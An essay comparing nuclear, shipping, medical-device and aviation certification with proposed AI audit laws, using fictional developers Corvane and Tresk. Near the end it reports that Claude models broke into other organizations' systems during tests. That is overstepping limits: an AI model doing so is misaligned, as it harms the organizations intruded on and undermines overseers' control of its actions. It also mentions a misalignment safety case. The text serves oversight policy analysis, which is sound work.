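A US reactor needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it can operate. To get one, the company has to submit an analysis of the design, the site and possible accidents, along with an emergency plan. A license lasts up to 40 years, and the commission can renew it for 20 years at a time.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise its oversight of reactors and reduce unnecessary burdens. Until then, the NRC had at least two of its own employees working at each site as resident inspectors, with free access to the plant and its records. They could stay at any one plant for no more than seven years. The NRC graded inspection findings from green to red by their importance for safety, and inspected plants with worse grades more often. Once a year it sent each operator an assessment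 and discussed it at a public meeting. Operators paid for nearly all of this through fees, but they could not choose or replace their inspectors.

Even inspectors who work on site can miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The plant had resident inspectors and good ratings, although rust and boric acid had been clogging its air filters for years.

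The commission had also hesitated to use its power to close the plant. In late 2001, its staff prepared to order a shutdown by the end of the year for crack inspections, but agreed to the owner's request to wait until February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision. California's ASSURE Act would create embedded evaluators, but officials reluctant to interrupt a profitable business could likewise delay acting on the evaluators' warnings.

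The nuclear industry also inspects itself. It set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant and gives it a confidential rating, which can affect the plant's insurance premiums. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, a motive the political scientist Joseph Rees summed up in the title of his 1994 book about the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*.

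The institute can't close a plant, and its criticism works best when a regulator can. It complained about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then wrote a damning letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left.

Frontier developers might also want to inspect one another, because a catastrophe involving one company's model could lead governments to restrict them all. But utilities in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they could show another utility's engineers around a plant without losing customers. Corvane would be much more reluctant to show Tresk its unreleased models. Inspections by former employees of several developers, employed by a separate institute, might work instead if the inspectors had to wait a year or two before joining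 another developer.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

British nuclear operators must justify their plants with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim, breaks the claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The regulator looks for flaws in the argument. This suits unusual designs, because the regulator does not need a detailed rule for every part.

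Corvane might claim that nobody could copy its unreleased model weights without its security team noticing. It would argue that the weights can leave its network through only two connections and that an alarm stops any large transfer. Its evidence might be a map of the network and the results of 12 monthly tests. A good reviewer would ask who can switch off the alarm, and whether a thief could copy the weights in small pieces over several weeks. Anthropic's chain of eight claims about misalignment, which METR reviewed, takes much the same form.

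A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses to find dangers. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The plane's safety case, finished the year before, should have identified the danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that BAE Systems, the contractor that wrote most of the safety case, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". BAE Systems did not make this clear when it presented the work as complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly checking it, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge failed to notice the gaps. Haddon-Cave thought the underlying problem was that everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more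 than 30 years, and so treated the safety case as a "tickbox" exercise.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by treating years of releases without a catastrophe as proof that its safeguards work. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and suggested the name "risk case" so that authors would look for dangers instead of reassurance. A law could also require the auditor to list every unfinished part of the argument, which QinetiQ could hardly have done without reading the reports.

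### Certifying shipping companies and their ships

The rules for managing ships safely grew out of disasters such as the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. In 1987 it left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The ship was in working order, but the crew had no reliable way to confirm that the doors were closed, and managers ashore had rejected requests for a warning light.

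The International Safety Management Code, which became compulsory for many ships in 1998, therefore covers how companies run their ships. It requires two certificates:

- The company needs a document of compliance, which lasts up to five years and depends on a yearly check.
- Each ship needs a safety management certificate, which also lasts up to five years, with at least one check around the middle.

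A shipping company must run its safety system for at least three months, in its offices and on its ships, before it can get full certificates. It must also appoint someone ashore who can take safety problems directly to top management. Illinois auditors will have to assess whether an AI developer's senior safety staff have enough power, and a simple test would be whether one of them has the same direct access.

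The country where a ship is registered is responsible for the ship's certificates, but it usually authorizes a classification society to do the checks. Classification societies are private organizations that set technical standards for ships and inspect them. Shipowners choose and pay the society, so they can shop around for a lenient one. They can also register in a country with weak oversight.

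Officials in the ports a ship visits provide an outside check. They can board foreign ships uninvited and detain any that are dangerous. Countries in Europe and the North Atlantic coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding. In a typical year, they carry out about 17,000 inspections and detain a ship in 3% to 4% of them. During a three-month campaign on safety management systems in 2007, inspectors found faults in these systems in about one in five inspections and detained 176 ships. Most of these ships would have carried valid certificates.

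Inspectors visit risky ships more often, so these figures do not show the share of all ships that are unsafe. They may be most useful for judging the certifiers. The Paris group publishes a yearly performance list of classification societies, based on how often inspectors detain ships because of faults the society should have caught. A shipowner who hires a society with a bad record can expect more inspections. A regulator could do the same for AI auditors by rechecking some of their findings and publishing how many faults each firm missed.

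However, AI has no good equivalent of a port for models that never leave the company.

Shipping also offers an alternative to the immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted hundreds of kilometers of coast, even though the Italian classification society RINA had certified it. French courts held RINA liable along with others, and France's highest court upheld this in 2012. Classification societies still certify ships despite the risk of large lawsuits, although their contracts usually limit what clients can claim and courts in other countries have been more lenient.

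### Certifying medical devices

In the European Union, the manufacturer of a high-risk medical device chooses and pays a notified body, a private organization that national authorities have approved to assess such products. The notified body checks the manufacturer's quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the device's technical file and clinical evidence. The manufacturer can't sell the device without a certificate from the notified body.

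The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) evaded these checks for about a decade. It got approval for breast implants filled with medical silicone, then filled most of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff removed the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived and showed them false records. French health officials exposed the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusually high number of ruptured implants. By then, around 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

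An inspector could have discovered the fraud sooner by comparing PIP's invoices with its sales, because the company had bought far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. But in 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules of the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to do more only if they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts later held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

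The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, closed several of these gaps. Notified bodies must now:

- audit the manufacturer at least once a year;
- make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test a sample of the products;
- check, for the riskiest devices where appropriate, that the amount of material the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made;
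- generally replace the lead auditor after three years in a row with the same manufacturer.

Certificates last up to five years, though in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen some of these rules, including the time limit.

An AI auditor could adapt the check on materials by comparing a developer's total computing with the uses it declares. If Corvane's chips ran for a total of 500 million hours in a year and its records of training, testing and customer use accounted for only 420 million, the auditor would ask about the missing 80 million. That would be enough to train the model in the earlier cost example, which took 76 million chip-hours. The gap might have an innocent cause, such as poor record-keeping, or it might come from a model that Corvane had left out of its framework.

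Surprise visits would help too, because a developer could tighten its filters or restrict access to model weights just before a planned audit. Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires surprise visits, but the auditor's contract could allow a few each year, limited to records and systems that the company can show without preparation.

The regulation also tightened the rules faster than certifiers could meet them. When it took effect, only about 20 notified bodies had approval to work under it, and a backlog of devices awaiting certificates built up. In 2023, the EU gave manufacturers of many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The backlog supports the trade groups' argument that an audit mandate needs enough auditors, but the regulation covered hundreds of thousands of devices, whereas Illinois will need auditors for perhaps ten companies.

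### The schemes side by side

The table covers US rules for aviation and nuclear power, international rules for shipping and EU rules for medical devices. The last two rows come from texts by the Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | What the check covers | Who certifies or audits | What the company must show before it operates | Renewal and inspection | Who pays | Who can stop operation |
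| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | Design, factory and each plane | FAA, partly through manufacturers' staff | That the design meets published rules | Maintenance rules for the life of the plane; continuing FAA oversight | Mostly taxpayers; manufacturers pay delegated staff | FAA |
| Nuclear power | Plant and operator | NRC | A full safety analysis | License of up to 40 years; resident inspectors and a yearly assessment | Operator, through fees to the NRC | NRC |
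| Shipping | Safety management of the company and each ship | Country of registration, usually through a classification society | At least three months of running the safety system | Company yearly, ship about halfway; renewal every five years; port inspections | Shipowner | Country of registration and port officials |
| Medical devices | Quality system and, for the riskiest devices, the design | Notified body that the manufacturer chooses | Technical and clinical evidence | Yearly audits and surprise visits; renewal every five years | Manufacturer | National authorities; the notified body can suspend a certificate |
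| Illinois | Compliance with the Act's safety section, including the developer's framework | Auditor that the developer chooses | No proof of safety | Yearly audit | Developer | Nobody under the Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Compliance with the framework; adequacy for very large developers | Auditor or licensed IVO that the developer chooses | No proof of safety | Yearly audit; IVO report at least every six months | Developer | Secretary of Commerce, for imminent catastrophic risk |

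The biggest difference is the burden of proof. In the four older industries, a company has to show that it meets the requirements before its product reaches the public, and it has to wait if the evidence is too weak. Under the AI measures, a developer can release a model on weak evidence unless an official can show that the model is dangerous. The Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order at a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

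The closest thing to a license in either AI measure is the disclosure statement, which contains almost nothing about safety. Under the federal bill, a developer would pay $10,000 for each day it operates without one, ten times the amount in the Illinois measure.

It also helps if several authorities can act separately. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. They protected passengers while the FAA, the agency that knew Boeing best, hesitated. The FRONTIER Act would instead rely on the Secretary of Commerce alone. Having several authorities increases the chance that one of them stops a safe product by mistake, and the MAX stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months, but the law should not depend on one person when a failure could kill thousands of people.

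### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators in these industries know far more about how the products they oversee fail than AI regulators do. According to the International Air Transport Association, airlines made 40.6 million flights in 2024 and had seven fatal accidents. When an aircraft part breaks, engineers can usually examine it and calculate how often the same part will fail on similar planes.

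Frontier AI has nothing like this record. Suppose that ten developers each operate one model for ten years. If each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of no catastrophe in the decade would be 0.999^100, or about 90%. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, it would still be 0.99^100, or about 37%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the yearly risk was 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100. The models would also change so much over the decade that their early record would be little help in estimating the later risk.

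Good statistics do not guarantee good decisions either. After the first MAX crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

AI models also change much faster than planes. Regulators first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the 12th version derived from it. Corvane made 40 release decisions in one year. If it needed a certificate for each release and each assessment took six weeks, about five releases would be waiting for approval at any time. The delay might sometimes be worthwhile, but competing companies and their customers would press assessors to hurry, much as commercial pressure affected Boeing's representatives.

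The shipping arrangement would suit AI better. An assessor could certify the company's management every year and then do a shorter check of each important new model. It would be difficult to decide which changes are important. To avoid closer checks, Boeing described MCAS as part of an existing system, and Corvane would have a similar reason to describe a much more capable model as a minor update. The assessor, not the company, should therefore decide which models to check, using the results of a few standard tests.

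Finally, the older industries have settled standards. A shipping inspector can measure the thickness of a hull and look up the minimum. There is no agreed minimum for how reliably an AI model must refuse to help with a weapon, and the model's most serious failure may be one nobody has seen before. An AI certificate should therefore list the tests the model passed and the risks nobody knows how to test for, because just calling the model safe would imply more knowledge than anyone has.

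### Starting before the knowledge exists

Regulators started several of these regimes with very little knowledge of the risks. The US government issued its first type certificate in March 1927, about three decades before it required airliners to carry flight recorders. American regulators licensed power reactors from the 1950s, but the first full study of the likelihood of a serious reactor accident appeared only in 1975. If legislators had waited for reliable statistics, early passengers and people living near reactors would have had much less protection.

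An early law can also require very little. In 1876, after shipowners had lost crews by overloading their ships, Parliament required British merchant ships to carry a load line, a mark on the hull that shows how deeply the ship may sit in the water. But the law let each owner decide where to paint the line. It became an effective safeguard only after Parliament took that choice away from owners in the 1890s and required a standard position. Illinois has made a similar start by requiring a framework but letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

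The older industries learned much of what they know about safety from disasters. Three Mile Island led to the nuclear institute, and the *Herald of Free Enterprise* helped bring about the shipping code. Waiting for a disaster would be unacceptable for AI risks that could kill thousands of people at once, so regulators need to learn from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and close calls from pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, and has shared the lessons without naming anyone. The FAA usually does not penalize people who report an unintentional violation, which gives them a reason to be honest.

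AI developers already have near misses to report, such as when Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Illinois will collect few of them, because most of its reporting categories require actual harm. The state's emergency management agency will cover incidents in its yearly report, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. A total such as "three losses of control" would not help Tresk's engineers avoid repeating a failure at Corvane. But the Act lets the agency include other information it considers relevant to safety, so it could explain how each kind of failure happened, as long as it revealed no trade secrets or dangerous details.
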